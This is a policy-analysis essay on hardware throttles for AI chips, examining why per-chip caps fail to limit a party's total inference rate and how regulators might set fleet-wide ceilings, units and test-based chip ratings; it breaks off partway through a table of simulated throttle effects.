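# Per-chip throughput caps and the total inference rate of a chip fleet

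## What a limit on each chip does and does not restrict

A per-chip throughput cap, or throttle, limits how fast an AI chip can compute. It is built into the chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip). Researchers have proposed throttles as a way to slow inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce output. Large AI companies run inference on fleets of many thousands of chips. A throttle limits the speed of each chip but not the number of chips in the fleet, and the total rate of inference depends on both.

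### Prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design study for a personal AI computer, divides inference into two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt and generates the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one by one. To avoid repeating work, the chip keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the key-value cache, which it reads again at every step.

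Prefill and decode load different parts of the chip. In both phases, the chip must fetch the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set by training) from memory before its arithmetic units can use them. In prefill, the chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to every token of the prompt, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. In decode for a single user, the chip fetches all the parameters to make one token, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The speed then depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the memory can deliver. In measurements from *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), prefill kept the processors busier and decode used more of the memory bandwidth, which fits this account.

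Operators put the idle arithmetic to use by batching, which means serving many users at once so that each fetched parameter contributes to many tokens. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for one decode step on a single chip, with short prompts, as the larger of two terms:

time per step = max( *pN* / *B* , 2*Nb* / *C* )

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth, *b* the number of users in the batch and *C* the arithmetic speed. The first term is the time to read the parameters. The second is the time to do one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each user. The terms are equal when *b* = *pC* / (2*B*). Up to that batch size, adding users does not reduce the speed each user gets.

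According to Erdil, the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and has 3.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. If it runs a model with 8 billion parameters of one byte each, reading the parameters takes 2.4 milliseconds, so one user receives about 410 tokens per second. The arithmetic for that user takes only 8 microseconds per token, so the chip could serve about 300 users at the same speed, for a total of 125,000 tokens per second.

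Real services do worse than this because each user has a key-value cache that must be read separately, even when requests are batched. In long conversations, the cache can become larger than the model's parameters. However, in the simulations of *SPAD* (2025), decode with large batches became sensitive to arithmetic speed. Models that reason at length before answering spend most of their time in decode, where *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that memory bandwidth and cache capacity set the rate.

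### Units of computing speed

The usual unit is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. The H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so a figure in FLOP/s is ambiguous without the bit length.

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the infrastructure vendor Introl, gives the example of Nvidia's H200, which performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of 15,832.

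Researchers more often measure whole fleets in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

Both measures count peak arithmetic and ignore memory, which matters a lot for inference. The H200 does about the same arithmetic as the H100, so it counts as roughly one H100e. But its memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.3, and by Erdil's formula a single user would receive tokens about 45 percent faster on an H200. The US export rule on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets thresholds for both memory bandwidth and TPP.

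Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that real work achieves. In the example above, serving a single user uses about a third of one percent of the H100's peak arithmetic speed. A full batch would in theory use all of it, though Erdil assumes sustained arithmetic reaches at most 70 percent of the advertised peak. Anyone who converts a limit in FLOP/s into tokens per second has to state the utilisation they assume, because it can change the answer by a factor of two hundred.

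### What a throttle does to a chip

The crudest way to throttle a chip is to lower its clock frequency. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) looked for more selective methods by simulating an A100, the H100's predecessor, and restricting one part of its memory system at a time. Cutting a resource to one eighth of its normal level lowered performance by up to about 80 percent. The useful number for a regulator is the throttle fraction, the share of its unthrottled inference rate that a throttled chip still delivers. At the largest loss, this was about 0.2, even though the resource was cut to 0.125.

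The same simulations show that a throttle can easily slow one phase of inference while barely affecting the other. An eightfold increase in the delay in reaching the L2 cache, a fast memory on the chip, reduced decode speed by 80 percent and prefill speed by 3 percent. Shrinking that cache to an eighth of its size reduced prefill speed by 80 percent and decode speed by 3 percent. *HyPAIC* notes that data centres commonly run prefill and decode on separate machines. An operator could therefore assign chips with slow decode to prefill and lose almost nothing on them, provided it had other chips for decode. Ma and colleagues intended their circuits for temporary use, with the chip running at full speed until a trusted signal triggers the slowdown. A permanent cap could presumably use similar circuits held at one setting, but it would have to restrict both phases.

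Even within decode, the choice of resource matters. Erdil's formula gives these results for the 8-billion-parameter model when a throttle cuts one resource to a quarter:

| H100 | One user (tokens per second) | Whole chip, full batch (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Unthrottled | 410 | 125,000 |
| Arithmetic cut to a quarter | 410 | 31,000 |
| Memory bandwidth cut to a quarter | 100 | 125,000 |

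The last row is too favorable to the operator because it assumes a batch of about 1,200 users with very short prompts. With realistic caches, the total would fall as well. The row above it is more surprising, because it shows that a throttle on arithmetic can remove three quarters of a chip's output while a single user notices no change.

### Why limit inference at all

Part of the case for a per-chip cap concerns speed. Ma and colleagues tie risk to how intelligent an AI system is and how fast it acts. On slower hardware, the system must either take longer, which gives people time to investigate, or switch to a weaker model. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that surpasses people, Aguirre (2023) argues that superintelligent systems "could operate hundreds of times faster" than humans.

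Aguirre also expects such systems to form aggregates much larger and more effective than groups of people. This concern is about the number of copies, and an operator can run as many copies of a model as the available chips allow. If the work divides into parts, slowing each copy does little to limit what the copies can do together, because twice as many copies at half the speed finish the same amount of work in an hour.

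Governments also care about the balance of computing power between states. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its 2026 rule partly to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. To assess the rule, CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, added up what China could buy under it and arrived at the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. It used the speed of a single H200 only as a conversion factor.

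### Chip speed, model speed and fleet rate

Suppose a company runs 1,000 H100s, or 1,000 H100e. A new rule halves the speed of every chip, which reduces the total to 500 H100e. The company then buys another 1,000 H100s, also at half speed, and the total returns to 1,000 H100e. Every chip complies with the rule, and the company can perform as much inference as before.

This kind of replacement works better for inference than for training. During training, chips that work on separate batches of data must keep combining their results. Erdil points out that in inference, separate copies of a model need no communication beyond sending each request to the right copy. A second thousand chips can therefore take half of the requests.

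Regulators first encountered this problem in training. US export rules of 2022 applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and officials lowered the threshold for some chips a year later. CSET suggests that they may have worried about Chinese companies using weaker chips "in greater quantities". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, described that strategy in June 2025, saying that the company uses "cluster computing to supplement single chips" (Free Malaysia Today, *Huawei CEO says China’s chips trail US by one generation*, 2025). The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that Huawei has every incentive to understate how well it can compete, so Ren's remark is good evidence that Huawei is pursuing this strategy but weaker evidence of how well it works.

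Unlike the fleet's total rate, the speed of one running model increases with more chips only up to a point. An operator can split a model across several chips so that each reads only a share of the parameters, but the chips must then exchange results many times for every token. Those exchanges take longer as the group grows, and past a certain size, adding chips makes the model slower. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, Erdil calculates a maximum of 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s. With the V100, an Nvidia chip two generations older, the maximum is 105 tokens per second and takes 102 chips. Measurements in *SnowballCost* (2026) also show that extra devices speed up a single request less than proportionally.

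So a throttle can limit the speed of one model even when the operator has unlimited chips, but the model's speed falls proportionally less than the chip's capability. A simpler version of Erdil's calculation, which ignores limits on network bandwidth, gives Llama 3 70B a maximum of 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s. With memory bandwidth cut to a quarter, the same equations give about 140 tokens per second on about 66 chips. Cutting arithmetic speed to a quarter does not change the maximum, because the operator can shrink the batch.

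Some proposals are unclear about which speed they would limit. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* lists a "speed limit" among the functions secure chips could provide, and defines it as a limit on a model's inference speed. A designer who reads this as a cap on each chip would build something with a different effect.

The fleet rate is the total inference computation that all the chips under one party's control can perform per second. This includes rented chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI. At its 2026 I/O conference, Google reported a volume of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, which the blogger mithils3 converts to about 1.2 billion tokens per second in *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*. That is millions of times the speed of any single stream in Erdil's calculations. The concerns about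 copies and about the balance between states are about this total, which a throttle does not cap.

Buyers are also limited by money, buildings, electricity and chip supply. Doubling the number of chips takes more of each, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A throttle on its own therefore effectively raises the price of each unit of inference, but a party that can pay may still buy as much as it wants. Chip supply is the tightest of these limits in the short run, because weak and strong chips compete for the same components. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, assuming that the supply of their shared memory parts cannot grow at all. Manufacturers can add capacity over time, which raises this limit without any decision by a regulator.

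## Deciding whose inference rate to limit and at what level

A regulator who wants to cap the total rate of inference must first decide whose inference to count. Existing law gives little guidance. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took a total of more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI during inference, compared existing compute thresholds and found that all of them attach obligations to training rather than inference.

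A limit on inference could apply to one AI system, one cluster of connected chips, one company, one country or the whole world. Each choice leaves a different quantity free to grow:

| Limit applies to | What it restricts | What it leaves unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | Computation by one model, or by several models working together | The number of separate systems |
| One cluster | Chips that share a site or a fast network | The number of clusters |
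| One company | All the chips the company controls | The number of companies |
| One country | All the chips in the country, or all those its companies use | Chips elsewhere, and the division of chips among companies |
| The world | All chips | Who holds them |

Separate copies of a model do not need to communicate, so ten clusters that each stay just below a cluster limit can answer as many requests as one cluster ten times the size. A country limit could count chips by territory or by the nationality of the user, and a company that rents a data centre abroad would escape only the first kind. Aguirre argues that developers can generally get around a local ban by moving, and so wants the strictest prohibitions to be international. A worldwide limit would prevent developers from avoiding it by moving, but one company or government could still hold the entire permitted total.

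### What the published proposals would limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them set compute thresholds, and three of those include a threshold for computing speed.

Aguirre's is the highest. Jurisdictions that host AI systems would impose a hard limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the "compute rate of AI model outputs", which they could adjust later. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define this rate in two steps. For any output of a model, Aguirre counts every computation whose result could have changed that output. The count includes the model's training and the work of any other models that supplied data, and it goes back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. The inference compute rate is the speed at which this count grows over a series of outputs:

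inference compute rate = computation used to produce the next output / time between the two outputs

Training happened before both outputs, so it adds nothing to the rate. Aguirre also approximates the rate of a model running steadily as the total speed of the cluster that runs it. This is correct if the whole cluster works on one series of outputs, but not if it serves many separate users. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, each token requires 16 billion operations, so a user who receives 410 tokens per second accounts for 6.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. With 300 users, the chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One user's answers cannot change another's, so the definition gives a rate of 6.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and the approximation gives one 300 times larger.

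Aguirre's threshold for oversight, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, is similarly ambiguous. In the main essay, developers would have to report the computation of every model above that rate. In the appendixes, the threshold applies to hardware, and any cluster with fast connections and that capacity would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, to keep running. Koopmanschap and Barten classify Aguirre's threshold as licensing, which fits the rule for clusters but overstates the rule for models.

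Their table also gives the speed thresholds for *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and co-authors to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It lists a prohibition above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and licensing above 10¹⁷. The plan's executive summary contains no figures in FLOP/s. The table does not specify whether the thresholds apply to a model, a cluster or a company, so a designer who borrows them would have to decide that.

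The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the cluster as its unit. It would place under monitoring any cluster with more computing capacity or more memory (1,280 gigabytes) than 16 H100s. Chips form a cluster if they share a site, if their servers exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they perform work together over a network. Koopmanschap and Barten's table lists only the 16-H100 limit, but for inference the memory limit can be stricter. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so ten H200s exceed the memory limit even though their arithmetic speed is only about 10 H100e.

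Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 with training in mind. The treaty would require approval for training runs starting at 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s take about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. The treaty has no cap on inference, so owners could keep running existing models on any number of monitored chips, although the treaty's technical body could slow the chips down to help inspectors distinguish inference from training.

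Scher and colleagues leave inference uncapped because they think inspectors can detect the creation of a new model much more easily than they can confirm that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. They accept that controls would have to extend to inference once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could automate a substantial part of AI development.

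### Converting the limits into chips

At the H100's peak speeds for 16-bit and 8-bit operations, the thresholds correspond to these numbers of chips, rounded:

| Threshold | Proposal | H100s, counting 16-bit operations | H100s, counting 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s, prohibition | Aguirre | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, prohibition | *A Narrow Path* | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, reporting or permission | Aguirre | 1,000 | 500 |
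| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, licensing | *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 50 |
| 16 H100e, monitoring | Scher and colleagues | 16 | 16 |

If a rule set a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s without naming a precision, an operator would count 16-bit operations, buy 100,000 H100s, and then run its models with 8-bit numbers at up to 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Newer chips make the problem worse because they also support 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and about four times as many 4-bit operations, so the same limit allows 44,000 B200s if it counts 16-bit operations and 11,000 if it counts 4-bit operations.

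This confusion already affects the proposals. In a footnote, Aguirre very roughly equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s. The H100 figure is right for 16-bit operations, but the B200 figure is close only for 4-bit operations. At 16 bits, the threshold would be about 440 B200s. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study of how compute caps would affect AI research, gives the example of a 5,000 trillion FLOP/s cap, which would let each actor own and use 5 H100s. That number also assumes 16-bit operations, and the same cap counted in 8-bit operations would allow only two H100s.

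One remedy is to write the limit in TPP, which already adjusts for bit length. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 whether counted in 16-bit or 8-bit operations. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent this way, which is why the last row of the table has the same number in both columns. They also exclude sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers equal to zero. Nvidia's advertised speeds often assume sparsity, which doubles them, so a rule that doesn't specify whether sparsity counts is ambiguous by another factor of two.

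A rule also has to state whether it counts the operations that chips perform, as Aguirre's definition does, or those they could perform. Even at 70 percent utilisation, Erdil's practical maximum, an operator would need about 144,000 H100s to perform 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, so a limit on operations performed permits over 40 percent more chips than the same limit on peak speed. A limit on peak speed is easier to check, since an inspector needs only the number and type of chips rather than a trustworthy meter on each one.

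### How the limits compare with existing fleets

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for all the chips that five large developers used in December 2025, including rented ones. The last two columns below show Epoch AI's medians divided by a company-wide limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. They assume that the chips are half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit, as the H100 is.

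| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Multiple of 10²⁰, 16-bit | Multiple of 10²⁰, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 17 | 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 16 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 12 | 24 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 10 | 20 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 6 | 12 |

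The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI infers the totals from electrical power, spending and data about individual sites. But even the lowest figure in the table, 551,000 H100e for SpaceXAI, is more than five times the limit. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and roughly quadrupled its capacity in each of the next two years. A company-wide limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision would therefore return OpenAI to about its capacity at the end of 2023.

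These totals include training and research. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, and half of its December capacity would still be almost nine times the limit. A regulator probably should not subtract the research half, because the same chips can usually do both kinds of work and a company could move them to inference at any time. Research also involves a lot of inference, such as using one model to generate training data for another. According to a legal analysis by Pistillo, reported in *Beyond Training*, the EU AI Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems that a company uses only internally. However, nobody has worked out what that means for inference.

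A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be even more drastic if it applied to the whole world. It would equal the throughput of about 100,000 H100s, while Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, estimate the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million.

### The case for limiting one system

Aguirre most likely meant the limit to apply to a single system. The essay describes it as a limit on the inference that "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)" can perform, and the appendixes would prohibit any model that exceeds it. Aguirre set the accompanying training limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, above the training compute of any model that existed at the time. It would be odd to pair that with a limit on each company's total inference, because several companies had already exceeded such a limit many times over.

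The argument for this reading is that one very capable system could be dangerous by itself. Extra inference can make a model more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times its normal inference. A threshold for training compute would miss it. The paper also cautions that returns level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra computation, so a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase.

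A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s probably would not restrict any such system. A very large model that uses a trillion parameters for each token and produces 150 tokens per second performs 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so more than 300,000 copies would have to work on a common task to reach the limit. It also would not restrict the example model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. If that model has 100 billion parameters and runs 10,000 parallel attempts at a problem, each at 150 tokens per second, its total is 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is below even Aguirre's threshold for oversight, though above the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path*. If the model instead makes a single attempt and reasons for 10,000 times as long, its rate does not rise, so a limit on rate can delay that kind of reasoning but cannot prevent it.

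The boundary of a system is also hard to enforce. Aguirre's definition prevents an operator from dividing cooperating models into nominally separate systems, because it counts any computation that could have affected an output. But the operator would have to keep records of those effects for every output, and Keep the Future Human ends the count wherever a person has significantly changed the input. Employees could therefore keep two groups of models' totals separate by editing what one group passes to the other, and many cases would depend on how much editing counts as "significant".

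### The case for limiting one company

A company-wide limit restricts the number of copies as well as the size of each system, and it applies regardless of where one system ends and another begins. It also addresses concerns about concentrated power, since a company running millions of copies of a modest model may have more influence than one running a single remarkable system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, made a related case for regulating AI developers as organisations rather than model by model. Regulation could begin when a company's annual spending on computing or AI research passes a threshold. The threshold would trigger obligations rather than impose a cap, but a regulator would have to measure much the same thing for either.

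The main objection is the amount of computing power that would go unused. A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would require OpenAI, whose products around one billion people use according to Epoch AI, to stop using about 94 percent of its computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a company-level rule that avoids most of this loss. The government would require each company to use set shares of its computing power for outside customers and for safety research, leaving the rest for making models more capable. If the share for customers were 100 percent, the company could do no frontier training. This rule suits a government that worries about the pace of AI development, but it would not limit the company's total rate of inference.

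A company-wide limit could also be higher. Holding the largest developers near their December 2025 capacity would require a limit of around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, 20 times Aguirre's. A regulator has to choose the number and the regulated unit together, because applying Aguirre's limit for systems to whole companies would produce a much harsher rule than he intended.

Suppose a government nevertheless adopts the strict version, under which no company may control more than 100,000 H100e (about 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision). One company has 40,000 H100s from before throttles became mandatory, and these run at full speed. Every new chip has a throttle and delivers 0.25 H100e.

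### Who controls a chip

To apply this ceiling, the government has to decide which chips count as the company's. Ownership is a poor test, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Their suppliers include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). The cap in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* limits the chips that an actor may "own and use". Read literally, it would exclude nearly all of OpenAI's fleet.

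Counting chips by who uses them also has problems. Google DeepMind belongs to a company with an enormous fleet, but Google rents many of those chips to other firms and assigns others to different internal work. If the rule treats DeepMind as the party, Google can keep chips elsewhere in the company and transfer them to DeepMind later. If it treats all of Google as the party, the count includes chips that outside customers are using. SpaceX complicates the count further because it trains its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Rented chips can change hands quickly, so a rule based on use would have to limit the peak number of chips a party uses, not the number it uses on a reporting date.

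For a company-wide limit, a reasonable definition is that a party controls a chip if it can decide what the chip runs, directly or through another party it directs. This covers chips the party owns and has not rented out, chips it rents, and its subsidiaries' chips. A cloud company would not control a chip while an independent customer is renting it, but would control it again when the contract ends. Limits on rented chips need further rules, since the cloud company must know who its customers are. For a national or worldwide total, which must count each chip only once, the chip's location is a simpler test than control.

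The words "through another party that it directs" matter because a company could easily split its fleet. In the worked example, the company could transfer its 40,000 legacy chips to an affiliate and then fill its own ceiling of 100,000 H100e with new chips. Together the two firms would run 140,000 H100e, and each would comply if the government counted them separately. Under the same ceiling, OpenAI could keep its entire December 2025 fleet by dividing it among 18 affiliates. Users would notice little difference, because each affiliate could run its own copies of the model.

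A test based on shareholding would catch ordinary subsidiaries but miss a firm in which the company holds a minority stake, even if that firm has agreed by contract to run only the company's models. Scher and colleagues deal with the equivalent problem for clusters by prohibiting actions meant to evade the rules. Governments may not break up or reassign chips to keep them below the threshold, and owners may not rotate small groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. A company-wide limit could include a similar clause, though officials would then have to prove intent.

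The rule could instead count together all the chips that run one developer's models under an agreement with that developer. This would cover the 18 affiliates without an inquiry into who owns them. It would also cover cloud companies that sell access to a developer's models from their own data centres, and the rule would have to specify whether those chips count toward the developer's ceiling, the cloud company's or both. The method fails for models whose parameters anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3, because people with no agreement with the developer can run them. Those people's chips would count only toward their own totals.

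## Calculating the highest rate a mixed fleet can reach

Once a regulator has settled which chips a party controls, the highest rate of that party's fleet is a sum over the types of chip in it. If the party controls *n*₁ chips that each deliver at most *r*₁, *n*₂ chips that each deliver at most *r*₂, and so on through *k* types, then the fleet rate *F* satisfies

*F* ≤ *n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*r*ₖ

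The actual rate is lower than the sum because chips fail, wait for data from one another and sit idle when few users are online. It cannot exceed the sum, however the work is divided, as long as each *r* is the highest rate that a chip of that type can reach on any inference work it might be given. This condition is hard to meet, mainly because prefill and decode use different parts of a chip.

The fleet in the worked example has two types of chip. If it contains *L* legacy H100s at 1 H100e each and *T* throttled chips at *c* H100e each, the formula becomes

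*F* ≤ *L* + *cT*

Suppose a rule fixes *c* at 0.25 and leaves *T* free. The party can then reach any rate *R* by acquiring (*R* − *L*) / *c* throttled chips. It needs 3.84 million of them to reach one million H100e and 7.84 million to reach two million. The total rate has no maximum, even though each throttled chip complies with the cap.

If the rule also limits the party to some number of throttled chips, the sum cannot exceed *L* plus *c* times that number. The count limit has to cover legacy chips too, or the party could buy more of them second-hand. A count limit without a throttle sets a maximum, but that maximum rises each time manufacturers release a faster chip.

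### Solving for the number of throttled chips

A regulator who starts from a ceiling *C* on the fleet rate can set *L* + *cT* equal to *C* and solve for the number of throttled chips:

*T* = (*C* − *L*) / *c*

In the example, this is (100,000 − 40,000) / 0.25, or 240,000 throttled chips. The party would own 280,000 chips in all. The legacy chips would make up one seventh of the total and supply 40 percent of the rate. Each legacy H100 uses as much of the ceiling as four throttled chips, so a party that scrapped all 40,000 could hold 400,000 throttled chips instead of 240,000.

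The next table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Ceiling (H100e) | Legacy H100s | Cap (H100e per chip) | Throttled chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 | 240,000 |
| Ceiling 10 percent higher | 110,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 | 280,000 |
| Ceiling 10 percent lower | 90,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 | 200,000 |
| Legacy chips 10 percent more numerous | 100,000 | 44,000 | 0.25 | 224,000 |
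| Legacy chips twice as numerous | 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.25 | 80,000 |
| Cap 10 percent higher | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0.275 | 218,000 |
| Cap twice as high | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Cap half as high | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0.125 | 480,000 |

A 10 percent change in the ceiling changes the allowance for throttled chips by about 17 percent, because the legacy chips use 40,000 H100e either way and the whole change goes to the throttled chips. The effect grows as the legacy fleet approaches the ceiling. With 80,000 legacy chips, raising the ceiling by 10 percent increases the allowance by half, from 80,000 to 120,000. If a party has more than 100,000 legacy H100s, its allowance is negative because it already exceeds the ceiling, and it would have to retire some of them before adding new chips.

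Changing the cap does not change the highest fleet rate if the regulator recalculates the allowance to match. Including legacy chips, a party with 480,000 chips capped at 0.125 H100e and a party with 120,000 chips capped at 0.5 H100e both reach 100,000 H100e. A tighter cap makes the same rate more expensive and reduces how much each undeclared chip adds to it. A hidden chip throttled to 0.25 H100e adds a quarter as much as a hidden H100.

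If the regulator instead fixes the number of chips first, a party with 240,000 throttled chips gains 2,400 H100e for every 0.01 by which the true cap exceeds the intended one. If the chips deliver 0.30 instead of 0.25, the fleet reaches 112,000 H100e, and counting the chips would not reveal the excess.

The cap should also be an absolute rate, not a fraction of the chip's uncapped speed. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e by Epoch AI's method. Throttled to a quarter of its speed, it would still deliver about 0.58 H100e, and 240,000 such chips would bring the fleet to 178,000 H100e. The correct allowance is about 104,000 of these chips.

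### Rated speed and delivered speed

A chip's rated speed is the peak arithmetic speed in its specifications, which TPP and H100e also measure. The *c* in the formula must instead be the delivered rate, which is the chip's speed on real inference work relative to an unthrottled H100 doing the same work. The two speeds differ whenever a throttle removes capacity that the work was not using.

*SPAD* simulated an H100 running decode for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, in batches of 64. Halving the chip's arithmetic capacity lengthened each step by only 22 percent, so the chip kept 82 percent of its decode rate. If a regulator rated such chips at 0.5 H100e and allowed the party 120,000 of them, they would count as 60,000 H100e but deliver about 98,000 in decode, and the legacy chips would raise the total to 138,000. A throttle on memory bandwidth has less effect on prefill.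 Removing 40 percent of the simulated chip's bandwidth made prefill only 17 percent slower.

Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, found a wider gap on real hardware. They lowered the core clock of an H200 from 1,980 to 780 megahertz while its memory ran at full speed. This cut the chip's peak arithmetic rate to 39 percent of its original value, but for answers of about 1,000 tokens, decode slowed by only around 1 percent in nearly every test. But prefill does slow down with the clock. Lowering the chip's power limit from 700 to 280 watts changed decode speed by less than 3 percent over most of the range they tested, because the chip was drawing less than 300 watts anyway.

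If a regulator treated such a chip as 0.39 H100e, the party in the example could hold about 152,000 of them and reach roughly 191,000 H100e in decode, almost double the ceiling. That figure is probably too high for a large commercial service. The models in the test had only about 4 billion parameters, and the software left the chip idle more than half the time, so idle time absorbed some of the slowdown from the lower clock speed. With 16 or more users and answers of 16,000 tokens, the lower clock speed did slow models with standard attention (the mechanism by which a model looks back at earlier text), and the 280-watt limit cut their speed by up to 44 percent.

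Chip designers can widen the gap on purpose. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) presents a search for the designs that perform best on language models while complying with US export limits. The best designs were 27 percent faster in decode and 4 percent faster in prefill than an existing restricted chip. If the throttled chips in the example were improved by the same amount, each would deliver about 0.32 H100e in decode, and the fleet would reach 116,000 H100e. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, already has 15 percent of the H800's 8-bit speed but 19 percent more memory bandwidth, according to specifications in *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

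A regulator therefore needs to test chips on inference work and compare them with an H100. The tests should cover both phases, a range of batch sizes and prompt lengths, and every precision the chip supports, and *c* should be the highest ratio measured. An average would be too low, since the owner can choose the work with the highest ratio. Ning and Wentzlaff also found that performance was much more predictable when limits on a chip's architecture were added to the usual speed measure, with a spread up to 42 times narrower than for peak arithmetic alone. Such limits could complement testing when a regulator has to judge a design before it is manufactured.

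The same reasoning applies to legacy chips. If the 40,000 legacy chips in the example were H200s, a regulator concerned about decode would have to count them as up to 58,000 H100e, because H200s have about 45 percent more memory bandwidth than H100s. The allowance would then fall from 240,000 throttled chips to 168,000.

### Throttles that slow only one phase

The most detailed evidence on how throttles affect prefill and decode comes from Princeton simulations by Ma and Forzani. They modelled an A100 cycle by cycle and ran matrix multiplications, which take up most of inference time, in the shapes typical of each phase. The decode runs used a batch of 128, and the prefill runs used a prompt of 4,096 tokens. They then restricted ten resources one at a time, cutting each to an eighth of its normal level or, if it was a delay, making it eight times as long.

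This table shows the share of the original speed that remained for seven of the ten:

| Restricted resource | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache capacity | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Delay in reaching the L2 cache | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Rate of responses from the L2 cache | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Access to each core's shared memory | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Clock of the on-chip network | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Clock of the main memory | 0.40 | 0.32 |
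| Width of the connection to main memory | 0.66 | 0.49 |

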